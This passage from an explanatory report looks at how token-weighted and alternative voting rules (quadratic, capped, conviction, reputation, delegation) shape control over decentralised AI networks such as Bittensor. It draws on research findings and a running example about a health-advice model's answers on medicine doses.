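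An honest majority has less protection when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake could keep that share if they produced at least 60% of the useful work and validators on the same side gave identical scores. When scores varied more, the honest participants had to produce 67% or 73% of the work. Reasonable people disagree a lot about health advice, such as whether a blunt answer is more dangerous than a refusal, so a dishonest score would be easier to hide in a health-advice subnet than in one with clear right answers.

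The algorithm also can't distinguish a dishonest minority from a perceptive one. Suppose C does not own Y, and gave X a low score because it had noticed that X's model sometimes recommended lethal doses. X would still get 68% of the miners' pay, and C would still lose half its income. C would lose less in a subnet with many miners, where X would account for a smaller part of its scores, but its low score for X would still have little effect until validators with more stake agreed. According to Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* (2026), validators have an incentive to predict where other validators' evaluations will converge. This is useful if the other validators are careful, but much less so if they all use the same poor test.

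Some subnets may soon stop relying on majorities. Bittensor lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, with "highest-stake-validator miner incentives". This appears to mean that the validator with the most stake would alone decide the miners' pay.

### The Triumvirate

Bittensor's scoring uses the token-weighted voting that Allen and colleagues describe, but participants do not vote on software upgrades, which can change the scoring rules by altering κ or replacing Yuma Consensus.

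Bittensor's *Governance*, the current official guide, says that privileged operations go through "sudo", a power to run any command on the blockchain. The Triumvirate holds this power through three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which was set up to support the network. *Token Transparency*, a disclosure document on Bittensor from the cryptocurrency research company Blockworks, adds that two of the three keys are enough to use sudo, and that the key holders are foundation employees whose identities the foundation has not disclosed. Another organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that add new entries to the blockchain.

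Large stakeholders used to have more say. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a Senate with up to twelve seats for the validators with the most stake behind them. A proposal needed the approval of more than half the Senate, and then a member of the Triumvirate had to put it into effect. Bittensor's developers have since removed the Senate from the software, along with every other form of voting on the blockchain. At least formally, control of the protocol was more concentrated in 2026 than in 2024.

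Outsiders can still check what the Triumvirate signs. For an upgrade in late August 2026, Rao Foundation published the exact code in *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, with instructions for rebuilding it and comparing the result. Anyone could therefore detect a secret change, but only the key holders could stop the upgrade.

### The planned two-stage system

Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) details a replacement designed by the network's developers. Up to 20 appointed proposers could submit changes. The Triumvirate would have seven days to consider each one, and a change would fail unless two of the three members voted for it.

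A proposal that passed would go to a group of at most 32 reviewers. Sixteen seats would go to the holders with the largest stakes among those registered on the root network, where validators compete by stake for a limited number of places. The other 16 would go to subnet owners, ranked by the highest average token price among their subnets that are at least 180 days old. The network would reassign the seats every 60 days. Anyone who qualified on both grounds would have only one vote.

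The reviewers would have between 24 and 48 hours to vote. If at least 75% voted in favour, the change would take effect at once, and if at least 51% voted against, it would be cancelled. Otherwise it would take effect when the time ran out. With 32 reviewers, and the percentages applied to all of them, opponents would need 17 votes to cancel a change. If 16 voted against it and the other 16 didn't vote, it would take effect. Under Uniswap's quorum, by contrast, a proposal fails if too few people support it.

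This plan would again give large stakeholders a veto, but a weaker one than the Senate had. The Triumvirate would lose its direct use of sudo but could still block any proposal, including proposals to replace its own members, because membership changes would go through the same procedure. People who use the AI services would have no seats unless they were also large stakeholders or subnet owners.

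Official pages conflict on whether the system is already running. A preview of the documentation, Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), describes it as "live as of June 24th, 2026", but the last edit to that page was on 19 June, five days before the stated launch date. *Governance* (2026) by Taostats, a data service for the network, says that on 11 June the code was unfinished and not yet on a development network. Learn Bittensor's page, updated on 3 August, carries a warning that the system is not on the main network.

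The June launch evidently did not happen, and the Triumvirate was almost certainly still in sole control at the start of December 2026. The August upgrade still needed the Triumvirate's signatures. In the version of its disclosure available in October, Blockworks reported no voting body in the software. Bittensor's list of releases, which covers October and some upcoming upgrades, includes none that introduces the new system.

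### The Covenant AI dispute and Steeves's roadmap

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the developer of the Covenant-72B model, left Bittensor and called the network "decentralization theatre". Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor in 2019, denied the company's accusations. The evidence on whether a few people can control the network is quite different from the evidence on whether Steeves did so himself.

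The official documents largely support Covenant AI's complaint about the structure. A network in which two unnamed employees can change the rules is not decentralised in the sense Allen and colleagues use, no matter how many miners it has.

They do not show that Steeves was in charge. The Triumvirate's members are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, and Blockworks records that Steeves stepped down as its chief executive in February, two months before the dispute. No key holder could approve an upgrade alone. However, Steeves is the only publicly named officer of the Rao Foundation, which develops the core software. As long as the key holders are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how much influence he has over them, and he can't easily prove that he has none.

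Steeves says he wants the network to work without him. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported his plans to introduce voting on the blockchain that summer and to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation ("Const" is his nickname). In June he published a longer roadmap, which aims for full decentralisation by December 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization*). Blockworks reports that the network also plans to stop relying on approved computers to run the blockchain and to use a system based on stake instead. Since the voting system has already missed its summer date, there is some reason to doubt that the network will meet the 2027 target.

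### Taking over a subnet

Stakeholders gained one real power in 2026, the ability to replace a subnet's owner. Before then, as Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains, an owner could stop managing a subnet and keep collecting 18% of its income, and investors could not remove them.

The new mechanism is called conviction. Someone locks up alpha in support of an account, either their own or another person's, and the account's conviction score rises with time. For a permanent lock of m tokens, starting from zero, the score after t days is

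$$c(t) = m\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where τ is currently about 43 days. The score therefore reaches 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Tokens that people lock in support of the current owner count in full immediately.

The July upgrade allowed a takeover once a subnet was more than a year old and total conviction exceeded 10% of its alpha. The account with the highest conviction score then became the owner. Taostats' *Conviction* explains that this rule was flawed because the total included tokens locked by the owner and unrelated investors, who could unintentionally help a challenger reach the threshold. In August the network changed the rule so that a single account must have both the highest score and conviction above 18% of the eligible alpha.

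Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives an example of a subnet with 6 million eligible tokens, where the threshold is 1.08 million. A validator called Bob permanently locks 1.2 million, while the owner has locked 250,000. If the number of eligible tokens stays the same, Bob takes over the subnet after about 100 days, with only 20% of the tokens and no vote. The holders of the other 80% can stop him only by locking enough tokens behind the owner or another rival.

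The waiting period makes a quick attack with borrowed tokens, like the one on Beanstalk, much harder, but it does not reveal what the challenger intends to do. In a health-advice subnet, Bob could remove the questions about lethal doses from the validators' tests because careful models were slower and cost more to run. Miners would then have no financial reason to get those answers right.

### Which decisions concern harm

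Most decisions in Bittensor are about money or software. Token prices set each subnet's budget, owners choose how to split it, and the Triumvirate approves upgrades to features such as wallets and staking. These decisions can still affect harm because, other things being equal, a subnet that produced fake voices for fraudsters would earn as much as one that translated medical leaflets if their tokens had the same price.

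TAO Daily reported that Steeves's plans would let proposers vote to cut off payments to subnets that were "clearly abusing the system", which in context seems to mean gaming the rewards. Proposers could use the same vote against a dangerous subnet, but the plan does not define harm or require anyone to consider it.

Bittensor publishes a *Delegates Charter*, whose signatories include the Rao Foundation. They oppose the misuse of AI and promise to "actively strive to prevent the spread of harmful content". The charter has no procedure for deciding what is harmful and no penalty for breaking the promise. It also commits signatories to explaining their votes in the DAO, although stakeholders no longer vote on the protocol.

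In practice, subnet owners and validators make the decisions closest to being about harm. An owner can design a test that gives a model no credit for recommending a dangerous dose, and validators decide how strictly to apply it. If a miner's model started recommending ten times the right dose for infants, validators with most of the stake could stop the miner's pay. They couldn't switch the model off, because it runs on the miner's own computers. The Triumvirate could pause the whole blockchain, but that would stop everyone's pay and leave the model running.

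## Other ways to weight votes

A community that doesn't want its richest members to decide everything can count tokens differently. It can make each extra token count for less, cap each person's votes, or give more weight to support that lasts longer. It can also ignore tokens and give votes to people, equally or according to their reputation. In theory, several of these rules greatly reduce a large holder's power, but they fail if the holder can vote under many identities.

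### Quadratic voting and square-root voting

Quadratic voting and square-root voting are different rules, though people often use the names interchangeably. In quadratic voting, each member has a budget of credits to spread over several proposals, and v votes on one proposal cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. In square-root voting, a member with t tokens has √t votes on every proposal, because voting doesn't use up tokens. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* recommends quadratic voting for choices among several options, such as dividing a budget, and notes that organisations generally use square-root voting for yes-or-no questions.

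Quadratic voting lets members show how much they care. A member spends 2v − 1 credits on her vth vote, so if she keeps adding votes until the next one isn't worth the credits, her number of votes will be roughly proportional to the strength of her preference.

Suppose the health-advice community gives each of its 200 members 100 credits for the year's proposals. One proposal would make the model refuse questions about lethal doses. Twenty members who work in emergency medicine strongly support it and spend 81 credits each, which buys them 9 votes each, or 180 in total. Another 150 members are mildly opposed and spend 1 credit each, which buys them one vote each. The proposal passes by 180 votes to 150, although it would have lost by 150 to 20 if everyone had one vote. The rule protects a minority that cares a great deal, whether or not that minority is right.

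*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that a price for votes is optimal under a wide range of conditions only if it is quadratic. That result depends on members acting separately, and they can do better by trading support. The paper gives the example of three voters with 3 credits each, who each care about a different proposal. If each voter spends all her credits on her own proposal, each proposal gets √3, or about 1.7 votes. If they agree to put one credit each on all three proposals, each proposal gets 3 votes for the same number of credits. A member who votes last and can see the running totals also has an advantage, because she can put her credits where they would change a result. Kovalchuk and colleagues therefore want votes to stay secret until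 everyone has voted.

Their main proofs concern the rule that takes the square root of a member's whole holding, and show that the Gini coefficient of the votes is always lower than that of the tokens, unless all holdings are equal. We can see why by ranking the holders by size, choosing any cut-off, and dividing every holding by the smallest one above it. Holdings above the cut-off are then at least 1, so taking square roots shrinks them or leaves them unchanged. Holdings below it are less than 1, so taking square roots enlarges them. The smaller holders therefore have a larger share of the votes than of the tokens, wherever the cut-off lies.

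By the same argument, square-root weighting can't lower the Nakamoto coefficient. Kovalchuk and colleagues state that it always raises the coefficient, but their proof doesn't show this. For example, if one member holds 980,000 tokens and two others hold 10,000 each, that member still has 83% of the votes after weighting, and the coefficient stays at 1.

In other cases the change is large. Suppose one member of the health-advice community holds 900,000 tokens and 100 others hold 1,000 each. Under token-weighted voting, she has 90% of the votes and can decide every vote alone. If each member's votes equal the square root of their tokens, she has about 949 votes and the others have about 32 each, so her share falls to 23% and she needs the support of 36 others to win.

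Weighting votes by the square root of tokens held can also equalise power too much. If three members hold 51, 48 and 1 tokens and each token is one vote, the first member has a majority alone and decides every outcome. Under the square-root rule, their votes are about 7.1, 6.9 and 1, so any two members have a majority and none has one alone. The member with one token then has as much power as the member with 51.

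Kovalchuk and colleagues suggest adjusting the effect by raising each holding to a power γ between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 gives the square root. Powers close to 1 give almost the same weights as token-weighted voting, and powers close to 0 give every account nearly the same weight.

### Caps on one voter's power

A cap is easier to explain. If nobody may cast more than 50,000 votes, the member with 900,000 tokens has 50,000 of the 150,000 votes, and the other 100 members can outvote her by two to one. Members below the cap keep all their votes.

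A cap limits a delegate who votes for hundreds of small holders as much as it limits one large holder, unless the community applies it to each holder before adding up the delegated votes. It also doesn't stop several large holders from voting as a bloc. Four members at the cap can cast 200,000 votes together without breaking the rule.

### Splitting tokens between accounts

Square roots and caps both give people a reason to split their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has √10,000 = 100 votes. If she moves 100 tokens into each of 100 accounts, every account has 10 votes and she has 1,000. In general, someone who divides t tokens equally between k accounts has

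$$k\sqrt{t/k} = \sqrt{kt}$$

votes, so four times as many accounts give her twice as many votes.

In the community with one large holder and 100 small ones, her share of the votes depends on how many accounts she uses:

| Rule | 1 account | 12 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-weighted | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Square root | 23% | 51% | 75% |
| Cap of 50,000 votes | 33% | 86% | 90% |
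| One account, one vote | 1% | 11% | 50% |

The large holder can regain her majority under square-root voting by splitting her tokens among twelve accounts. If she splits them among 900 accounts of 1,000 tokens each, her accounts look like everyone else's, and she has 90% of the votes under any rule based only on accounts. With more accounts than that, both square-root voting and one account, one vote give her a larger share than token-weighted voting would. These rules therefore reduce a large holder's power if she honestly keeps one account, but can increase it if she poses as many people.

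Kovalchuk and colleagues concede that quadratic voting is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, but they say the problem doesn't affect a version in which members can cast votes equal to the square root of their whole holding on as many proposals as they like. That version is vulnerable too if members can move tokens between accounts, because the arithmetic above applies to each proposal separately. Quadratic voting with free credits has the same weakness. If every account gets 100 credits, one account can cast 10 votes on a proposal and two accounts can cast 20 between them, whereas a single account would need 400 credits to cast 20.

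### One person, one vote

A community can remove the advantage of having many accounts by giving votes to people rather than accounts. This requires proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has registered only once. The community could then give everyone one vote or apply square roots and caps to each person's total holding.

Somebody has to compare each applicant with everyone already registered to make sure nobody registers twice. Government documents make this possible, but they exclude people who have none and reveal members' identities. World, a blockchain-based identity system co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans irises instead. People don't need documents for this, but they can't change their irises if the data leaks.

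Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy after registration. With a zero-knowledge proof, a member can show that she is on the list of verified people without revealing which of them she is. The initial check is still needed, and so is trust in whoever carries it out. Allen and colleagues conclude that identity checks conflict with the privacy norms of blockchain communities and that existing solutions are imperfect.

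The people with the most relevant experience may be the least willing to register. Someone who has survived an overdose could tell the health-advice community a lot about how the model should answer questions on lethal doses, but she may not want her name or iris scan on a list of people who vote on the subject.

A credential also can't show that its holder makes her own decisions, since she could sell her vote or lend someone her login. Registering AI agents instead of people wouldn't help either, because one owner can run a hundred agents. The technical standards for agent identity are immature. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached their final form.

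Even a perfect register does not settle who should be on it. If only token holders may register, they all have an equal vote, but the parents who use the model still have no say. If anyone may register, a group that cares about one answer can recruit thousands of supporters who will never use the model.

### Conviction voting

In conviction voting, support builds up over time. Members put tokens behind a proposal and leave them there, and the proposal passes once its accumulated support reaches a threshold. In the usual form, the accumulated support on day t is

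$$y_t = \alpha\, y_{t-1} + x_t$$

where x is the number of tokens behind the proposal that day and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of earlier support that carries over. If x stays the same, support approaches a maximum of x/(1 − α). The conviction scores that decide who owns a Bittensor subnet rise along the same kind of curve.

Suppose α is 0.9 and the threshold is 300,000. Members with 40,000 of the health-advice community's 1,000,000 tokens want a warning on every answer about painkillers. Their support is 40,000 on the first day, 76,000 on the second and 108,400 on the third. It passes the threshold on day 14. A group with 25,000 tokens would never reach it, because its support can't exceed 250,000.

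This helps a patient minority and makes a short loan of tokens less useful. But a member with 200,000 tokens would reach 380,000 on the second day, so large holders can still pass proposals faster. The formula also doesn't count votes against a proposal. The painkiller warning passes with 4% of the tokens behind it even if everyone else dislikes it, unless opponents put their tokens behind a rival proposal to undo it.

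Allen and colleagues point out that conviction voting rewards long-term commitment but prevents quick changes of direction. If the model started recommending ten times the right dose for infants and members with 100,000 tokens responded immediately, the correction would not pass until the fourth day. The community could set a lower threshold for emergencies, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

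### Reputation and expertise

Reputation is harder to buy than tokens if members can't transfer it. ETHOS would weight votes by expertise and participation. *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for combining several such signals, with an explicit weight for each.

Explicit weights are easier to inspect, but choosing them is a decision about who governs. Suppose a pharmacist scores 1 for expertise and 0.2 for participation, while a member with no medical training who votes on everything scores 0 for expertise and 1 for participation. If expertise counts for 60% and participation for 40%, the pharmacist has 0.68 votes and the other member has 0.4. If the weights are 30% and 70% instead, the pharmacist has 0.44 votes and the other member has 0.7.

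A pharmacist's expertise can at least be checked. A professional body has examined her, and the community can test how often the model gets a dose wrong and compare the result with her estimate. It is much less clear who could certify an expert in ethics. A degree in moral philosophy shows that someone knows the arguments, but philosophers with the same training disagree about whether a parent's need for a quick answer outweighs the risk of helping a person in crisis find a lethal dose, and no test can show which of them is right. If existing members award the title of expert, they will probably choose people who agree with them, and if the founders award it, they can decide later votes in advance through their choice of experts.

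The community could give experts extra weight on factual questions only. This would require separate votes on the factual question of how often the model is wrong and the moral question of how much error is acceptable. A single vote on whether the model should answer freely, warn or refuse combines the two, so a pharmacist with three votes would also have three times as much say on the moral question.

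### Evidence from DAOs that don't vote by token

DAOstack, a platform for running DAOs, weighted votes by reputation, which members couldn't transfer. Each DAO usually assigned it at the start or by later votes. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó, 2025) covers all 92 DAOs on the platform, from the first in 2019 until the last users left in 2023. Half of them had three members or fewer. Among the active DAOs, larger ones tended to be more unequal. In dxDAO, the most active, 16 of 489 members held a majority of the votes, and the Gini coefficient was 0.90. But in Genesis Alpha, which had 268 members, the coefficient was 0.38, and a majority required 62 members.

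Davó sees this as an example of the "iron law of oligarchy", the tendency of groups that begin democratically to end up controlled by a few. Long-standing members do more of the work and earn more reputation, so reputation accumulates with them even if it can't be sold.

DAOstack let people bet tokens on whether a proposal would pass, and a proposal with enough bets in its favour no longer needed the support of half of all voting power. The designers hoped that independent forecasters would place the bets, but 83% came from members backing proposals in their own DAO, and nearly a third of proposals had bets from the people who had written them. Wealthier members could therefore make it easier for their own proposals to pass.

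Most of DAOstack's Gini coefficients are well below those of Aave and Uniswap, but the comparison is biased against tokens, because anyone can buy a tiny holding, while a DAO has to choose to give someone reputation. Davó did not systematically compare DAOstack with other platforms.

*Census of the Ecosystem of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Peña-Calvin, Arroyo and colleagues, 2024) covers about 30,000 DAOs on several platforms, including DAOstack and DAOhaus, where members typically grant one another voting shares. Larger communities again tended to have more concentrated votes. Concentration isn't inevitable, though, since a significant number of DAOs of various sizes were egalitarian by design.

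The most direct evidence for giving each person one vote comes from *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023), which examined voting power in ten DAOs. Decentralisation gradually declined in DAOs that weighted votes by tokens and increased in those that gave each person one vote. This is what one would expect if members can accumulate tokens but can't hold more than one vote each. With so few DAOs, though, differences in size, purpose or membership could also explain the result.

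### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested how people respond to different rules for voting on an AI model's behaviour. Their platform, Inclusive.AI, runs discussions and then holds votes using DAO tools. They interviewed ten American journalists to help choose a suitable video, then recruited 114 US adults who used generative AI and paid them $30 each. About 51% of these participants were Democrats and 22% Republicans.

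The participants considered a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and GPT-4's interpretation of it. They told a chatbot whether they found the interpretation useful and why, and then discussed it with one another. Finally, they had 48 hours to vote on how future models should handle political videos. They could keep the current model, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

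Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups of 27 to 30 people. Two groups used quadratic voting, so putting 4 tokens on an option gave it 2 votes. The other two used a method that the paper calls both "weighted" and "ranked", in which people also divided their tokens between the options but each token counted as one vote. Under each method, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while in the other group 20% of the members had 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. The participants did not know which group they were in.

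This table gives the average share of their tokens that participants put on each option, and their average rating of the voting process out of 5:

| Group | Keep current model | More facts | User feedback | Analyse emotions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
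| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

The option "more facts" came first in every group. According to the paper's abstract, voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but these figures give little support for that. They also count each participant equally, so they don't show which option won in the unequal groups once the early adopters' extra tokens were included.

The effects on perceived fairness are clearer. Participants worried less about unexpected outcomes if they had used quadratic voting (a regression coefficient of 0.48) or had equal power (0.40), and the two together had an additional effect. Equal power also raised their sense of political equality (0.81). The abstract attributes this to quadratic voting as well, but the paper's reported coefficients for political equality are for equal power. Overall satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, and the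 highest rating came from people who had used quadratic voting with very unequal power. One participant liked that someone with more tokens would get only the square root of that number in votes.

Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. They can't know this from the experiment, because no group used one person, one vote.

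How fair a rule seems may also depend on the stakes. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* describes field research in which people thought simple majority voting most legitimate for low-stakes questions that didn't divide them. For high-stakes, polarised questions, they preferred to score or rank the options. Decisions about harm are often high-stakes and polarised, though a choice about how to summarise a debate has much lower stakes than one about lethal doses.

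A survey of perceptions can't show whether a rule prevents domination. The researchers gave each participant one account and free tokens, so nobody had to buy influence or had much reason to seek it with extra accounts. In a real community, members could be just as satisfied with a square-root vote that one person had won with twelve accounts, because they wouldn't know. Their satisfaction also can't show whether they chose the least harmful option. Researchers would have to test the resulting models to find that out. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the vote.

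## Low turnout, quorums and delegation

In most of the DAOs that researchers have measured, most tokens aren't used to vote, so the members who do vote have more power than their holdings suggest. Communities try to correct this by requiring a minimum turnout, called a quorum, or by letting members delegate their votes. But a quorum can reward people for not voting, and delegation can concentrate power further.

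### Why members abstain

A common explanation, which goes back to the economist Anthony Downs in the 1950s, compares what a vote is likely to achieve with what it costs. Let p be the probability that a member's vote decides the result, B the benefit to her if her side wins, and C the cost of voting, including the time it takes to understand the proposal. If she cares only about the result, she should vote when

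$$pB > C$$

Suppose a member holds 100 of the health-advice community's 1,000,000 tokens. If the right policy on painkiller doses is worth $50 to her, and her votes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter, pB is half a cent. The half-hour she would spend reading the proposal is worth more to her than that, even if voting is free. A member with 200,000 tokens needs the same half-hour, but she might have a 1 in 4 chance of deciding the vote and far more money at stake. Small holders therefore have much less reason to read the proposal and vote than large holders do.

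Fees make low turnout worse. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that voting on a blockchain costs small holders much more per vote than large ones. More people take part in Uniswap's free informal polls than in its binding votes, although the binding votes attract more tokens. Removing fees may not help much, however. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, research on public elections has not shown that digital voting raises turnout. *Social Choice Around Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Talmon, 2023) attributes low participation partly to members' limited time, knowledge and attention, which removing fees doesn't increase.

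The comparison changes if a member cares about other people. Suppose one policy would prevent ten serious poisonings, and she values preventing each at $10,000. B is then $100,000, and pB is $10, which might justify half an hour of reading. But this assumes she knows which policy is safer. If she has only a 55% chance of being right, she is almost as likely to cause the poisonings as to prevent them, and the expected benefit falls to $1. Abstaining may then be the responsible choice if the people who do vote know more than she does.

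### How low turnout empowers a large holder

Suppose a large holder with a share w of all tokens disagrees with most of the other voters. A fraction T of all tokens votes, hers included, so the others cast T − w. Let m be the margin among the others, meaning the difference between their votes for the two sides divided by their total. Their preferred side leads by m(T − w) before she votes, and she can reverse the result if

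$$w > m(T - w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{mT}{1+m}$$

If half of all tokens are cast, including hers, and the other votes split two to one, T is 0.5 and m is 1/3, so she needs just over 12.5% of all tokens. Fábrega and colleagues give the same example, with whales who hold 12.6%.

In the health-advice community, a member with 130,000 tokens would have enough to change the result. If members cast 500,000 tokens in total, 370,000 come from the others, with about 247,000 for warnings and 123,000 for answering freely. Her tokens bring the total for answering freely to about 253,000, so that option wins.

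The share she needs falls in proportion to turnout:

| Turnout | Others split 55 to 45 | Others split 2 to 1 | Others unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |

The formula treats turnout as fixed. If the other members expected her to vote, more of them might turn up to oppose her, but she can often avoid this by voting at the last minute. Pahari and colleagues found only one DAO out of 48 that hides the running total, and only four with rules against late swings. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and on the last day Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

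### How many members vote

Turnout figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Balietti and colleagues cite an average participation rate of about 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. On Cardano, a blockchain whose token is ADA, members had actively delegated only about 15.7% of all ADA for voting in March 2026, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026).

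Not all DAOs have low turnout. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that members of a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain cast an average of 64% of voting power on proposals. Members lock up tokens to vote and can have their votes automatically follow another member's, which probably explains part of the higher turnout. Turnout was typically lower on critical proposals, where a mistake could do the most damage.

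Turnout in a single vote can also understate how many people take part over time. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* cites Switzerland, where about 45% of voters take part in an average referendum, but 80–90% vote in at least one over four years. Low turnout on each proposal is less worrying if different members of the health-advice community vote on the subjects they know than if the same few people vote every time.

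When a community votes on more proposals, each may get less attention. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) tested this with data on 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals came with roughly 11% more active voters, meaning those who voted at least once. Above that level, the same increase came with only 6% more. Votes also became slightly less concentrated as the number of proposals rose to about 17 a quarter, and more concentrated after that. In the median case, the three largest voters cast 89% of the votes.

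The turning point could lie anywhere from about two to 34 proposals a quarter. Busy quarters may also differ in other ways, for example because members are in a dispute. But the measure may understate the problem, because someone who votes on one proposal out of 20 counts as active for the whole quarter. The number of active voters can therefore rise while turnout on each proposal falls.

Turnout doesn't necessarily rise when there are fewer proposals. According to a report described by DL News, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the number of proposals fell by at least 60% at each of six large DAOs in 2025. Median participation also fell at all of them except Lido, which had introduced new voting rules. The number of votes cast still rose at all six, which suggests that members were delegating more of their tokens.

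### How a quorum can reward staying home

A quorum is meant to stop a few members from deciding for everyone. But if it counts all votes, including those against, opponents can sometimes defeat a proposal by not voting. If the quorum is 200,000 votes, a proposal to let the health-advice model answer freely passes with 150,000 votes for and 60,000 against, because the total of 210,000 votes meets the quorum. If the opponents had not voted, the total would have been only 150,000 and the proposal would have failed.

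Opponents who don't vote take a risk, since the proposal passes without opposition if its supporters reach the quorum of 200,000 alone. A public running total reduces this risk because opponents can wait to see how many supporters vote, and vote only if the proposal is going to reach the quorum without them.

Most DAOs avoid this problem by counting only votes in favour towards the quorum, as Uniswap does. Opponents then gain nothing by abstaining, but supporters who don't vote make a proposal more likely to fail. Lido and Frax also let some proposals pass unless enough members vote against them. Members who don't vote then help the proposer, as they would in Bittensor's planned review stage. Pahari and colleagues point out that only trusted members can be allowed to start such votes, because an attacker could otherwise wear the community down with repeated harmful proposals.

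Cardano measures approval against active stake instead of setting a quorum. Since members had delegated only 15.7% of all ADA, a proposal that needs 67% of the active stake could pass with about 10.5% of the total. A quorum of half of all ADA would have blocked every proposal. Cardano's rule lets proposals pass when few members take part, but it weakens protection against capture because taking control then requires less ADA.

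Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, base a quorum on how confident a community can be that the votes so far reflect what the majority wants. If each of 1,001 members has one vote, a lead of 12 is weak evidence when only 100 have voted, because a split of 56 to 44 could easily be chance. When 990 have voted, the remaining 11 can't overturn the same lead. The lead a proposal needs should therefore depend on how many members have voted and how much time remains. Bhatt and colleagues tested such a rule on past votes at Polkadot, a blockchain with a 28-day voting period. With a 2% tolerance for error, the rule would have settled the median vote on day 11, and its decisions would have differed from the final result in fewer than 2% of cases.

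The rule would help a community that needs to correct a dosing error quickly, but it assumes that supporters and opponents are equally likely to vote early. Members might also change when they vote to exploit it. The test compared early votes with the final count, so it can't show what members who never voted would have wanted.

### Facebook's 2012 vote

From 2009, Facebook held a user vote on any proposed policy change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In late 2012, Facebook proposed to abolish these votes and to share data more freely with companies it owned, such as Instagram. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes. But Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result would have needed over 300 million votes. Turnout was less than 0.1%, and Facebook went ahead with the changes.

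Token wealth and fees cannot explain this, since every user had one free vote. The threshold itself gave people little reason to take part, because the total was hundreds of millions short and no user could expect her vote to matter (p in the formula was practically zero). Facebook could reasonably say that 669,000 volunteers might not represent a billion people, but it had no better evidence that the other users agreed with the changes.

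A DAO usually keeps its existing rules if too few members vote, whereas Facebook could impose new ones if turnout missed its threshold. The default outcome can therefore matter as much as the size of the quorum. If the health-advice model already reveals lethal doses, a quorum makes that harder to stop, but if the model refuses such questions, the same quorum makes it harder for a small group to remove the protection.

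### When delegation improves decisions

Delegation makes voting less work, because a member chooses a delegate once instead of reading every proposal. In liquid democracy, members can vote directly or delegate their votes to anyone, and a delegate can pass those votes on to somebody else. Members can usually take their votes back.

Fábrega and colleagues show that delegation can spread power when most members were previously inactive. In the example with 50% turnout, a member needs just over 12.5% of the tokens to overturn a two-to-one margin. If inactive members delegate another 300,000 tokens to many different people, turnout rises to 80% and she needs more than 20%. But if they all choose one delegate, that person controls 30% of the tokens and can overturn the margin alone.

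Delegation can also make a group less accurate, even if the delegate knows more than anyone else. Suppose five members with one vote each must judge whether the health-advice model gets more than one dose in 200 wrong. One is a pharmacist who is right 80% of the time, the other four are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all five vote, the majority is right about 86% of the time. If two members delegate to the pharmacist, she has three of the five votes, so the others can't outvote her when she is wrong, and the group is right only 80% of the time.

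Whether delegation helps depends on how much more accurate the delegate is than the voters who delegate. If the other four members are right only 55% of the time, a direct vote gives the right answer about 69% of the time, and they should let the pharmacist decide.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) defines the gain from delegation as the probability that the group is right with delegation minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes directly. The gain is about −6 percentage points in the first case and +11 in the second. The paper applies two tests to a delegation method. Under "do no harm", any loss must almost certainly become negligible as the group grows. Under "positive gain", delegation must produce a real improvement in at least some kinds of large group.

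According to *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), theorists have found that delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting if members choose their delegates independently and mildly prefer competent ones. Under these conditions, no delegate collects too many votes. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) extends the tests to voters whose judgements are correlated. This matters for health advice, because ten pharmacists who rely on the same outdated dosing table will make the same mistake.

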